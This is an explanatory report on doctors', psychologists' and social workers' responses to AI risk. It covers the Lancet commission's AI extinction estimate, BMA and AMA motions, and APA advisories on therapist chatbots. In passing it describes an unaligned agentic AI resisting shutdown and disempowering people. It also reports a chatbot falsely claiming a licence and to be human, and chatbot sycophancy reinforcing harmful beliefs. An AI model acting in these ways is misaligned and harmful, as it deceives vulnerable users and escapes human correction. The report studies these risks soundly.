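For most threats the modellers could project past trends. They had no comparable record for AI or nuclear war, so they relied on expert judgement and on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran in 2022. There, 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and 80 subject experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes by 2100. The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, while the AI specialists put it at 3 per cent.

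An expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, in round numbers, that AI killed all 8 billion people now alive and that each would otherwise have had 40 more years of healthy life. The loss would be 320 billion DALYs. The expected loss is 1.28 billion using the superforecasters' probability, barely above the one-billion mark, and 9.6 billion using the specialists' probability, close to the published figure. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His estimate gives an expected loss of at least 32 billion, which would put AI ahead of obesity as the largest threat on the list.

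The commission's own calculation is more complicated than this example because it has to allow for catastrophes that fall short of extinction and for how much of the danger policy could remove. If policy could remove only half, all three results would halve, and the superforecasters' would drop below a billion. But the example shows that AI's place on the list depends heavily on whose probability one accepts.

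Both groups' forecasts are open to doubt. The specialists know the technology, but some chose the field because they already feared AI. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known fairly soon, and that success may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. Both groups also answered before GPT-4 was released.

The same arithmetic explains the estimate that preventing nuclear conflict could avert 133 million deaths, which Rzeczpospolita describes as immediate deaths. The researchers multiplied an enormous death toll by a low probability. As Portfolio points out, they do not claim that a nuclear war would kill only 133 million people. A 2.7 per cent chance of a war that kills five billion people, for instance, gives about 133 million.

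The commission's measure also stops in 2100. If the model cuts off losses at that date, an extinction in 2090 would count for only ten years of lost health among people who would have lived into the next century, and for nothing among people who would have been born after 2100. Many who worry about extinction think the loss of future generations is the worst thing about it, so they would consider 10.4 billion far too low even if the probability were right.

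### Four AI dangers under one label

The commissioners included both malicious uses of AI and dangers that don't require anyone to have bad intentions. Common Dreams quotes the report on several ways AI could cause a catastrophe: someone could use it to design a biological weapon, it could be involved in launching nuclear weapons, or ransomware, which locks computer systems until the victim pays, could hit hospitals and financial institutions around the world.

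The last danger is loss of control through "the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". An agentic system carries out tasks on its own, and "unaligned" means the same as misaligned. The commissioners describe such a system adopting intermediate goals that lead it to disempower or eliminate people, especially if it gains access to financial networks, infrastructure or machines.

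The label matters because the two kinds of danger call for different remedies. Screening synthetic DNA orders could stop a terrorist from making a pathogen but would do little about an AI system that resists shutdown. A minister who read only the headline might conclude that the threat came entirely from criminals and hostile states, and that AI in the hands of a well-meaning company posed no such threat.

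The commission's categories also overlap. Its account of nuclear conflict includes the use of nuclear weapons by AI, so the same catastrophe could belong under either of the top two threats. The commissioners count 22 nuclear weapons accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, which gives nuclear war a partial record, but there is no comparable six-decade list of near misses for AI.

### What the commissioners concede and recommend

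The commissioners acknowledge "wide divergence" among the forecasters on AI. El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear* reports that the commissioners say their projections depend on the chosen scenarios, the quality of the data and how well anyone can anticipate technical and political change. For obesity the uncertainty is modest. *Dall’obesità alla guerra nucleare*, a secondary account on Beppe Grillo's blog, reports a range of 19.5 to 26.9 billion DALYs, so the top is about 1.4 times the bottom. For AI, the specialists' probability is 7.5 times the superforecasters', and that ratio does not include any disagreement about the size of the harm.

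Sceptics have accused the AI industry of citing numbers that nobody can test, as *Rzeczpospolita* notes, and the objection applies equally to the commission's figure. *The Lancet*'s editorial partly answers it by saying that the aim is to prompt action, not to rank threats. Ibrahim Abubakar, a commissioner and epidemiologist at University College London, likewise said the purpose was to show policymakers where they could do most good, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future*. But because the threats are measured in a common unit, a policymaker who wants to know where money does most good will compare the totals. It would have been more honest to give AI a range, or to leave it at the top of the pyramid without a single number.

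The commission's main recommendations are that governments build health systems that are ready for these threats, invest much more in breakthrough innovation, and create a standing monitor to track the threats and update the estimates. It also calls for countries to act together, because no government alone can manage AI or nuclear war for its own population.

These three measures are milder than the moratorium that the five physicians supported in 2023. A stronger health system would save lives after an engineered pandemic, but it could not help if people permanently lost control of an advanced AI system. The monitor may be the most useful of the three for AI, because its yearly review could replace forecasts from 2022 with newer ones.

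### Whether a journal's warning persuades

Outlets from Barbados to Hungary carried the commission's warning, but this coverage does not show that the warning persuaded readers. An experiment on another prominent journal suggests that speaking out can even reduce readers' trust in a journal. In October 2020 *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. Floyd Zhang tested the effect of that endorsement in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023). He randomly assigned several thousand Americans either to learn of the endorsement or to see unrelated material about the journal, then asked how much they trusted *Nature* and offered them its articles about COVID-19.

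Donald Trump's supporters were the people *Nature* most needed to convince, but those who saw the endorsement trusted the journal much less and requested fewer of its articles on vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general less. Among Biden's supporters, the gains in trust were small and mostly not statistically significant. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

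The result only partly applies to the commission. An endorsement implies that the other candidate's supporters are wrong, whereas a warning about bioweapons need not offend either party. Doctors also have a clearer claim to speak about threats to health than a science journal has to speak about elections. Zhang tested ordinary Americans, while the commission addressed ministers, funders and defence officials, who may react differently.

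A bigger worry is that AI shares the list with income inequality, climate change and cuts to foreign aid, all of which divide American voters. Readers who regard those entries as politics may dismiss the warning about AI too, while those who already trust *The Lancet* on those subjects may take AI more seriously because it appears beside them. Zhang's experiment cannot settle which effect is larger, because it tested only one partisan message. Researchers could test this directly by showing some people the AI warning alone and others the full list of 17, then asking both groups about AI and the journal.

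The commission may be more useful to doctors who are already concerned about AI, because they can now cite *The Lancet* when they ask their association to take a position, though its delegates would still have to vote for it.

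## Medical associations: how doctors' delegates vote on AI policy

A British doctor who wants the British Medical Association (BMA) to act on the *Lancet* commission's warning cannot bring a motion on her own. Delegates make BMA policy at the annual representative meeting each June, where they vote on motions from the association's constituent bodies. According to the BMA's guidance for members, these are the local divisions, the regional and national councils, the armed forces and occupational health committees, the junior members forum, and conferences such as those of the consultants and the medical students. In the United States, a proposal may start in a county society and go through a state association to the American Medical Association (AMA). Delegates in both countries have passed a good deal of policy on AI, nearly all of it about AI in medicine.

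### A motion on catastrophic AI risk, step by step

Suppose that a general practitioner (GP) had drafted this hypothetical motion for the BMA's 2026 meeting:

> That this meeting notes that AI scientists disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and:-
>
> i) believes that catastrophic AI risk is a matter of public health;
>
> ii) asks the BMA Board of Science to review the evidence on AI and biological weapons;
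>
> iii) calls on the BMA to lobby the UK Government for an international moratorium on self-improving artificial general intelligence.

She would first have to persuade a constituent body, most likely her local division, to submit the motion. It could fail there if her colleagues preferred to send one about pay or training posts. The division's deadline was 9am on 1 April, almost twelve weeks before the meeting opened in Brighton on 22 June.

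Other routes to the annual meeting started earlier. Retired doctors had to submit motions by 16 February for a conference on 12 March, according to the BMA's *2026 Retired members conference* (2026). The retired members committee then ranked the motions that the conference had passed, before any went forward to the annual meeting.

Delegates can still vote on late events through emergency motions. The Jewish Chronicle's *Doctors’ union votes to pause implementation of NHS antisemitism review* reports that in June 2026 they passed one about a review of antisemitism in the National Health Service (NHS) that had come out only weeks before. If an AI system had helped to cause a serious disaster in May, supporters of the hypothetical motion could have tried to submit it as an emergency motion too.

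The BMA advises members to keep a motion to about 150 words, and its agenda committees usually prefer no more than four subsections. Each subsection should make one point and follow from the opening words without depending on the others. The GP's motion has three subsections and about 60 words. The guidance also warns against quotations, which may be inaccurate or go out of date, so she would have to quote the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in her speech instead.

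When drafting the motion, the GP will find it hardest to follow the advice to propose something the association can do. The BMA has no say over what an AI laboratory builds, but it can ask its own Board of Science for a review and lobby ministers, which is why the motion asks for those things. Authors must also consider whether their proposal would harm patients or disadvantage particular groups. Her narrow moratorium would pass that test more easily than a ban on all AI research.

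Divisions ignore some of these recommendations. In 2025, the Buckinghamshire division brought an AI motion with six subsections and more than 300 words to a special meeting, and delegates passed all of it.

The GP's motion would probably have failed at the next stage, the agenda committee. The committee receives hundreds of motions a year and decides which of them the meeting has time to debate (BMA, 2024). The rest go into a second part of the agenda, from which delegates can vote to debate a few as "chosen motions". In 2026 the GP's motion would have competed with motions on doctors' pay, assisted dying and the General Medical Council (GMC), all subjects on which many delegates have strong views and direct experience.

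The committee can also put forward its own text. Pulse's *BMA to oppose Government replacing GMS negotiations with ‘informal processes’* prints an example from the 2026 agenda. The East of England regional council had submitted a motion about contract negotiations for GPs in England. The agenda also contained a committee version, for the same council to propose, which extended the demand to negotiations for every branch of practice across the UK. Similar treatment could help the GP, because a composite motion on AI would have a better chance of being debated, but her concern might be reduced to one clause in a text about note-taking software.

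If the motion reached the floor, delegates could vote on each part separately. In June 2025 they passed all but the sixth part of a seven-part motion against the American data company Palantir as a supplier to the NHS (BMA, 2025). They can also carry a part "as a reference", which means they note it without formally endorsing it.

The most likely good result for the hypothetical motion is partial success. Part ii could pass comfortably, because a review of the evidence on biological weapons commits the association to little and falls within medical expertise. Part iii would require doctors to take sides in a dispute among computer scientists, and they could reject it or carry it as a reference. Newspapers might then report that the BMA had backed a motion on human extinction, when delegates had only asked a committee to review evidence.

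A motion that passes becomes a resolution, which the association hands to the appropriate body to implement. The Jewish Chronicle points out that the BMA has no executive power over the NHS, though it may write to the health secretary to set out its position. It has even less power over AI companies in California. The GP would have gained a policy that BMA officers could cite to ministers and journalists. Whether they did so would depend on how much time they gave it alongside their other work, such as negotiating doctors' pay.

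### What BMA delegates have decided about AI

The BMA's delegates have debated AI several times, and by 2023 they had a policy acknowledging both AI's potential benefit to patients and its risks. They went into much more detail in September 2025, at a special meeting on the government's ten-year plan for the NHS. The BMA's *Resolution report of the SRM* gives the full text of three AI motions and the result for each part.

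The motion most favourable to AI came from the Birmingham division. It supported "responsible use", made safety, equity and patient benefit conditions for adopting a tool, and called on the association to advocate for AI in healthcare. Delegates passed all three parts.

The Gateshead division's motion was warier. Delegates agreed that AI may invent facts and may not safely summarise complex clinical discussions. They demanded that every AI-generated clinical record carry an alert notice and that the government not tie NHS funding to the use of AI. By a two-thirds majority, they called for a review of the evidence on clinical AI and for the BMA to provide a legal opinion on doctors' liability. The last part committed the association to supporting members who refuse to use AI software, but it passed only with a clarification that limited it to "untried and untested" software.

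The Buckinghamshire motion dealt mostly with data and blame. It opposed a single patient record open to pharmacies, councils and charities, and insisted that the government accept responsibility where it imposes AI tools that no clinician checks.

Delegates came closest to addressing a danger outside medicine in the first part of the Gateshead motion, which described AI and weaknesses in NHS computer systems as "a threat to national security". They had in mind hackers, outdated operating systems and data leaving the country. A supporter of the hypothetical motion could cite this vote as a precedent, since delegates had already accepted that AI could endanger more than their own patients, but hacked hospitals are a very different danger from a loss of human control.

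Other BMA bodies have emphasised different points. In May 2025, GP representatives met in Glasgow and voted to support AI for tasks such as transcribing consultation notes, and they also wanted legal protection from liability for errors beyond their control (Pye, 2025, *Doctors support the use of artificial intelligence in general practice*). Four months later, the special meeting warned about the safety of AI summaries. The two positions are compatible, because a doctor can like the software and still want a warning on its output, but a journalist could quote either one as the view of British doctors.

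The annual meeting discussed AI again on 23 June 2026. BMA's *Highlights from ARM 2026* (2026) lists AI as its own item, alongside medical ethics and international relations, but doesn't include the wording of the motions or the votes, which are in a separate download. The comparison of policies below therefore leaves that session out.

Officers do not always wait for a vote. CARE's *BMA warn about risk to NHS data from AI* (2026) reports that David Strain, who chairs the BMA's Board of Science, published a warning in May 2026 about AI platforms that manage NHS data. He argued that the question was no longer whether the health service would use AI but who would control the data, and recommended a strategy for "data sovereignty". A doctor worried about catastrophic risk might find it quicker to persuade one such chair than to persuade a division, an agenda committee and the delegates, but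 the chair's statement would carry less authority than a vote.

### From Lexington to the Kentucky House of Delegates

The AMA's House of Delegates makes policy by voting on resolutions. Many of its members come from state medical associations, which have their own houses of delegates and take proposals from local societies.

In August 2026 the Lexington Medical Society submitted a resolution on AI to the Kentucky Medical Association's house of delegates. In the resolution, which appears in the association's *Augmented Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2026), the society asked the association to press for continuous clinical validation of AI tools, both before and during their use on patients, and to affirm that the treating physician keeps "ultimate authority" over every recommendation an AI system makes. The society's stated reasons included the speed of the new algorithms and the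 danger that biased training data would worsen care for underserved patients.

The state association referred the resolution to a reference committee, a small group that hears arguments from members and then recommends that the house adopt, amend or reject a resolution. If the house adopts it, the state association can act on it at once, and its delegates can take the idea to the AMA. The Lexington resolution does not include a request for them to do so. A county society that wanted national action would need to add a clause instructing the state's delegates to submit a resolution to the AMA.

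Local societies also draw on national policy. The Lexington doctors cited AMA policies to support their demand, but they got some details wrong. They described policy H-480.939 as covering medical education, whereas its text concerns oversight, payment and legal liability. They also credited policy H-480.940 with establishing "augmented intelligence" as the preferred term, though its text only uses the term. A reference committee can correct such mistakes. The Lexington example suggests that a local society finds it easier to bring a proposal that national policy already covers, because the doctors who write it can borrow most of the argument, which they could not do for a resolution on human extinction.

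Members can bring resolutions to the AMA through its sections for particular groups, as well as through state associations. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, brought one to the section for physicians in private practice. She was responding to a pilot project in Utah that let a company called Doctronic have AI renew prescriptions independently, a bill in Congress to explore letting approved AI systems prescribe drugs, and a Texas policy group's model law for an autonomous AI "provider". She wanted the AMA to draft model laws that would bar AI from replacing a physician in prescribing or managing care, and stop the national federation of medical boards from enabling AI to hold a licence.

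### How the AMA arrived at physician oversight

The AMA passed its first AI policy in June 2018 and called the technology "augmented intelligence", according to *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy* in Becker's Hospital Review. The term describes software that strengthens a doctor's judgement without replacing it. A second policy followed in 2019, mostly on payment, regulation and liability. Delegates voted on both policies, but each began as a report by the board of trustees, so a small group of officers had framed the debate.

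The trustees' next long report met more resistance. Delegates argued over it and two resolutions at the AMA's annual meeting in Chicago from 8 to 12 June, then postponed their decision until November, according to MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns*. Two details place the meeting in 2024. Bobby Mukkamala became president-elect there, and Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* describes him as the outgoing president in June 2026, which fits the AMA's one-year terms. The policy that came out of the postponed report also carries the AMA's code for its 2024 interim meeting.

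One resolution would have made "augmented intelligence" the preferred term, and the other dealt with insurers that use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Members mostly liked the aims but doubted the details. Some asked what counted as an AI-powered service and whether every tool needed the same safeguards. Christopher Libby, an emergency physician in Los Angeles, argued that doctors could not tell patients about every use of AI because they did not know which algorithms were running in their own records systems. He wanted the companies to disclose more. Steven Kroft, who edits a pathology journal, complained that the report did not address fake research papers, which language models make easier to write and harder to detect.

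The delay appears to have improved the policy. The version delegates adopted in November, which Tyroch reprints in full, calls for journals to require authors to disclose their use of AI and to bar AI systems from authorship. Kroft had called this subject a "significant omission" in June. The policy also lists many facts that developers should disclose to buyers, including where the training data came from and how the system performed in tests.

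The November policy requires that clinical decisions influenced by AI include points at which a "qualified human" can intervene, meaning a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The greater the possible harm to the patient, the earlier the physician should step in. The physician should also be able to override the system, "with few exceptions". The policy rejects voluntary compliance by companies as insufficient and calls for national rules. Many people worried about catastrophic risk share that position, but the policy applies only to AI in healthcare.

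In June 2026, AMA delegates opposed letting autonomous or semiautonomous AI replace a physician's review when a health plan decides whether to pay for care, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). The AMA will campaign for regular audits of these tools, with an extra audit whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. Delegates also asked for standards that would let doctors see the evidence behind a program's advice. The wording reproduced in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) requires AI tools to "be used at the direction of the treating physician".

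In an AMA survey, 61 per cent of physicians worried that AI was leading insurers to deny more requests to approve treatment, and 75 per cent said denials had increased over five years. The survey measured doctors' impressions, so neither figure proves that AI caused the increase. The results still help explain why delegates agreed on insurers' software more readily than they might on AGI, since many had spent hours on the telephone arguing about a refusal.

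### The World Medical Association's physician in the loop

National associations such as the BMA and the AMA also have an international forum, the World Medical Association (WMA), best known for its Declaration of Helsinki on medical research. In Porto in October 2025, its general assembly adopted a statement on AI that aims to cover all uses of the technology in medicine, including research (WMA, 2025).

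The central rule of the WMA's statement is "physician-in-the-loop", which requires a licensed physician to review AI outputs and have the final say before they affect a patient's care. Engineers often use the broader term "human in the loop" when a person must approve what a machine does. The statement still allows AI to work independently on specific, well-defined tasks, provided that a human remains accountable. It doesn't explain how a physician could review every output of a system that works independently.

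Some of the WMA's statement is meant to protect doctors as workers. Software now records clinicians' keystrokes, voices and prescribing habits, and the WMA wants their consent before anyone uses this data beyond direct patient care. It also says employers should not use the data to set unrealistic quotas. For patients, the WMA wants the right to refuse AI where feasible and to ask for an assessment by a human.

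### What the policies cover

| Text | Who decided | Main risks addressed | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA policy, November 2024 | House of Delegates, on a trustees' report | Errors, bias, liability, privacy, insurers' decisions; also misinformation | None |
| BMA motions, September 2025 | Delegates at a special meeting | False records, liability, data breaches, unequal access; also national security | None |
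| WMA statement, October 2025 | General assembly | Errors, bias, loss of skills, surveillance of doctors; also environmental harm | None |
| AMA policies, June 2026 | House of Delegates | Insurers' decisions, unexplained clinical advice | None |
| Kentucky Medical Association resolution, August 2026 | Lexington society proposed it; state house to decide | Unvalidated tools, bias | None |

These texts deal mainly with risk in professional practice. When they address wider social harms, such as misinformation, it is usually because those harms also affect patients or hospitals. None mentions human extinction, engineered pandemics or a permanent loss of control, and none takes a position on AGI.

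Doctors' delegates and people who fear losing control of advanced AI both call for human control, but they mean different things by it. A physician who reviews an AI system's output can reject a wrong dose, but only if the system stays within its task and the physician can recognise the mistake. This safeguard does not protect against a system built outside medicine that evades its developers' oversight.

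### Patient safety or defence of jurisdiction

Physician control is the most consistent demand in these policies. Doctors may insist on it because AI makes mistakes that only a trained clinician will catch, or because they are defending their jurisdiction, in Abbott's sense, against a new competitor. In a dispute in August 2026, the AMA had to defend its position against people who thought a supervising doctor might make care worse.

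The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) published "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?", an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, the investor Vinod Khosla and two others. (The AMA owns the journal, but an essay in it is not AMA policy.) The four wrote that generative AI already equals or beats doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expected autonomous AI to be ready for some, perhaps many, real clinical workflows by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

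Their boldest claim was that a physician working with AI may do worse than AI alone. Most doctors assume the physician improves the results by correcting the AI's errors, but a physician may also overrule the software when it is right. Clinicians are sometimes poor judges of when to trust a model, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) explains in its summary of the essay. If the doctor's wrong corrections outnumber the right ones, supervision lowers accuracy. Reliance on AI could also erode doctors' skills, which would make them worse supervisors over time.

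Medical Economics' essay *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) offers suggestive evidence. It lists studies in which a system called AMIE outperformed physicians in simulated examinations, ChatGPT o3 had the best diagnosis rates on complex cases, and another AI system improved diagnostic accuracy at lower cost. Results may be worse in a clinic, where real patients miss appointments or conceal how much they drink. However, o3 dates from 2025, and developers have since released stronger models.

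The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied while presenting a new AMA framework on doctors' role in the age of AI. In an interview with Axios, he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test was practicing medicine, which he called "an art". The point about chest pain is about safety, but the other argument is about what counts as medicine. That argument would hold even if the software made fewer mistakes than any doctor, because it assumes that the physician's real work is something software cannot do.

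Sumant Ranji, a physician who writes about quality improvement, offered a better defence. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement as a reason for caution about the essay's prediction. Researchers in the field usually separate the structure of care, the process and the outcome. A correct diagnosis is part of the process, and patients benefit only if somebody acts on it in time, they can afford the treatment and they take it. A study showing that AI diagnoses better than doctors therefore does not establish whether patients diagnosed by AI would live longer.

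Safety also explains many of the specific votes. BMA delegates worried about invented facts in medical records, which can mislead the next doctor who reads them. AMA delegates worried about insurers' software that refuses treatment without giving an understandable reason. At a GP conference covered by Pulse, a speaker defended taking the patient's history in person, arguing that "humans aren't logical" and a doctor has to tease out the facts. Still, about 81 per cent of physicians in the AMA's March 2026 survey said they used AI at work, for jobs such as documenting conversations and finding research (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026).

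Safety alone does not explain why the person in the loop must be a physician. A pharmacist can catch a dangerous dose, and an experienced nurse can notice that a patient is much sicker than the software indicates. Both are licensed and answer to regulators. The WMA wants other professionals consulted but reserves the final decision for the doctor. It also says that using the term augmented intelligence "enables more effective advocacy" for the profession, openly admitting that the term has a political use.

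Doctors' associations make almost the same argument about human competitors. In June 2026 the BMA's delegates called for limits on the work of advanced practitioners, who are not doctors, and for a review of their effect on patient safety. Emma Runswick, the deputy chair of the BMA's council, complained of a "blurring of the lines between doctors and non-doctors", according to BMA (2026). The AMA also opposed calling physicians "providers", which groups them with other clinicians, at the same meeting where it adopted the policies on insurers' AI. Fierce Healthcare notes that the AMA uses similar language in its campaigns against "scope creep", the expansion of other professions into medical work. The physician and commentator Vinay Prasad, who thinks the *JAMA* essay's central claim is entirely possible, joked that he hadn't seen doctors so angry "since they were called providers".

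The essay's authors also stood to gain from their own prediction. Neal Khosla, one of the four, runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic he says he founded to prove that AI could outperform humans at the core thinking of medicine. The publishing critic Kent Anderson called the essay "basically an ad in editorial clothing", as quoted in The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*.

The two motives are hard to separate while doctors still improve on what AI does alone, because both lead to the same rule. A large trial could separate them if it randomly assigned patients to AI alone, doctors alone or doctors with AI, and those treated by AI alone had the best health a year later. An association concerned only with safety would then drop its demand for a physician in the loop for that kind of care. The AMA's policies leave some room to do so. They allow a few exceptions, and since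 2019 they have required developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for failures. Whyte's remarks suggest that the AMA's leaders would find other reasons to keep the demand.

This matters for catastrophic risk mostly because a government that has heard doctors oppose advanced practitioners, AI prescribing and the word "provider" may assume that their next warning about AI is also meant to protect their jobs. Doctors who wanted to campaign on the risk of human extinction from AI could reduce this suspicion by keeping the subject out of motions about staffing and liability.

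### Fear of discipline

Doctors who go beyond motions and letters may put their careers at risk. If the police arrest a doctor at a protest, the regulator can investigate and the employer can begin its own proceedings. BMA delegates discussed this problem in June 2025, when they considered a motion on climate change from the Lothian division in Scotland.

BMA delegates agreed that climate change is a public health emergency and that doctors have an ethical duty to call for urgent action. They condemned regulatory complaints and workplace punishment against doctors who join peaceful climate protests. They also asked a BMA committee to push for explicit protection in employment contracts, workplace policies and GMC procedures, according to O'Connor, in *BMA backs protections for doctors involved in climate activism, citing employment concerns*.

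But delegates voted down the part that would have required the BMA to give legal and professional support to doctors under investigation for their activism. They carried another part, on lobbying to clarify in law that such protest is legitimate, only as a reference. So the association would argue for protesters' rights in general but would not promise to support an individual doctor whose licence was at risk. Delegates may have worried about the cost, or about making an open-ended promise to members whose conduct they could not predict.

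The vote offers some encouragement to supporters of a motion on AI, because it shows that delegates will declare a global threat to be a medical matter even when it arises outside medicine. It offers less to anyone planning to blockade an AI company's office. Most delegates accepted the case for climate action but still refused to guarantee help, and the evidence for catastrophic AI risk is more contested.

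Fear of discipline probably deters few doctors from milder activism such as proposing a motion or signing an open letter, which is lawful and ordinary. Lack of time, the most common barrier in Kotcher and colleagues' climate survey, is a more likely reason not to take part. A doctor who refuses to use her employer's AI software on safety grounds runs a greater risk of discipline, because the dispute is about how she does her job. The BMA has promised to support doctors in such disputes if the software is untried and untested.

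## Psychologists and social workers against chatbots presented as therapists

Doctors' associations want a physician to supervise AI, but psychologists and social workers faced chatbots that offered something like therapy with no clinician involved. Many were on Character.AI, an app where users create fictional characters and chat with them. The American Psychological Association (APA) asked the federal government to investigate and then published two health advisories. In Illinois, social workers promoted a bill that became law in about six months. Both campaigns concerned people already using chatbots, and neither raised catastrophic AI risk.

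### False credentials and the Federal Trade Commission

In December 2024 Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against deceptive business practices. According to Dupré's *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*, two lawsuits against Character.AI prompted the letter. Megan Garcia filed the first in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The second, filed in Texas, also argued that the app's many "therapist" characters broke laws against practising without a licence.

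Evans shrewdly presented the problem as deception. A chatbot's claim to be a licensed psychologist is false however good its advice is, so the FTC could act without deciding whether chatbots make patients worse, a question on which there was little research.

Character.AI answered that every chat has a notice that the character is not a real person, and that characters with words such as "therapist" in their names carry a further warning. Dupré tried a popular therapist character with over a million chats. It claimed to have a licence and a Harvard degree. When she asked whether it was a real person, it said yes, which contradicts the notice and makes it weak protection for users.

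At least one commissioner received the letter, according to Creative Collaboration's *Certain AI chatbots may endanger teens, says American Psychological Association* (2025), a repost of a Mashable report. In February 2025 Evans warned an FTC panel that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others, according to The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025). By then he was also objecting that these chatbots tended to reinforce the harmful beliefs that therapists learn to challenge. In an example from the court documents, reported by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), a teenager known as J.F. asked for an opinion on a conflict with his parents, and the chatbot replied that "your entire childhood has been robbed from you".

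The best-known case only partly fits the complaint. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Psychologists sound alarm over AI ‘therapists’* reports that Setzer had used a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychologist, but Dupré describes a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot. Both accounts can be true, since users of the app may talk to many characters. But a rule against false credentials would have removed only the chatbot claiming to be a psychologist, not the romantic one.

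### How the APA issues a health advisory

In a health advisory, a panel of experts reviews the research on a danger and recommends what to do about it. The American Psychological Association (APA) issued one on social media before it issued one on AI. Thema Bryant, then the APA's president, formed a panel to examine the scientific literature and draft recommendations on adolescents' use of social media (American Psychological Association, 2023).

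The APA can issue an advisory without a vote of its members or of the Council of Representatives, which adopts its formal policies. This lets it act quickly, and it published its two AI advisories within six months of each other in 2025. It also meant that opponents on the council could not remove clauses. Advisories are not binding, however. In a follow-up report on social media, the American Psychological Association (2024) pointed out that its recommendations "are not professional practice guidelines".

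The *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), the second AI advisory from the American Psychological Association, lists its writers at the end. Most of the 15 panel members were university researchers, but a few worked for companies, including the founder of a firm called Wayde AI. Three APA employees led the work, including the association's deputy chief of advocacy for science and technology. Involving a lobbyist probably helped turn the findings into requests that a legislator could use, but it also gives critics a reason to ask whether the evidence shaped the requests or the other way round.

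The advisory shows what these people concluded, but not how many of the association's members agree. The American Psychiatric Association, which has the same initials, is more explicit about this. Its committee-approved paper *Social Media Use in Youth* (2026) states on the first page that its contents may not represent the views of the officers, the trustees or all members.

### The advisories of June and November 2025

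The American Psychological Association's first AI advisory, *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* (2025), came out on 3 June. Its panel included Dorothy Espelage, who studies bullying (UNC School of Education, *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails*, 2025), and Linda Charmaraman, who had contributed to the association's work on social media (Wellesley Centers for Women, *Talking to AI*). The panel called AI's effects on adolescents "nuanced and complex" and did not recommend keeping teenagers away from AI.

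The panel's main worry was simulated relationships. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the panel's argument that adolescents may not be able to tell a chatbot's imitation of empathy from real understanding, and so may place too much trust in characters that present themselves as friends or mentors. The panel wanted developers to protect young people from exploitation and manipulation and to make strong privacy settings the default. Another member of the panel, writing in Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?*, cites a survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used AI companions, though this figure does not show how many were harmed.

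The second advisory followed on 13 November and covered people of all ages who use chatbots or wellness apps for their mental health. The American Psychological Association panel distinguished general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from apps built for emotional well-being. Some studies link these apps to less stress, loneliness, depression and anxiety, although large, high-quality trials are lacking. The panel found no studies of general-purpose chatbots strong enough to support firm conclusions, but it cited cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm, eating disorders and delusions.

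The panel also explained how a chatbot might make someone's mental health worse. Developers train many models to be agreeable (a tendency called sycophancy) and design products to keep people using them. A user with a distorted belief gets agreement, returns for more and holds the belief more firmly. For somebody with obsessive-compulsive disorder, a chatbot that offers reassurance at any hour can feed the compulsion to seek it. These mechanisms are plausible and draw on familiar psychology, but the panel had no estimate of how often they cause serious harm.

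| Audience | What the November advisory asks for |
|---|---|
| Companies | Constant reminders that the user is talking to AI; less flattery, memory and humanlike design; independent audits before release; a route to human help in a crisis |
| Legislators and regulators | A ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals; better oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); privacy by default; money for research |
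| Clinicians | Questions to patients about their chatbot use; closer attention to vulnerable patients; advice on what is safe to share |

The panel criticizes chatbots for not understanding a user's history, but this conflicts with its request that developers limit chatbots' memory so that users don't feel they are in a continuing relationship. A chatbot that doesn't remember earlier conversations may draw users in less, but it is also less likely to notice that someone is getting worse.

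### Testimony, a federal inquiry and its causes

The APA took the same arguments to Congress. On 3 September 2025 Vaile Wright, who later helped lead the November advisory, told a House subcommittee that AI should "augment, not replace" clinical judgement (see her written statement, Wright (2025), in *Examining Opportunities to Advance American Health Care*). Two weeks later Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, spoke to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of, by his count, over 173,000 psychologists, students and affiliates. He asked Congress to outlaw chatbots that pose as psychologists, doctors or lawyers, and to require independent tests of any AI system that children might use.

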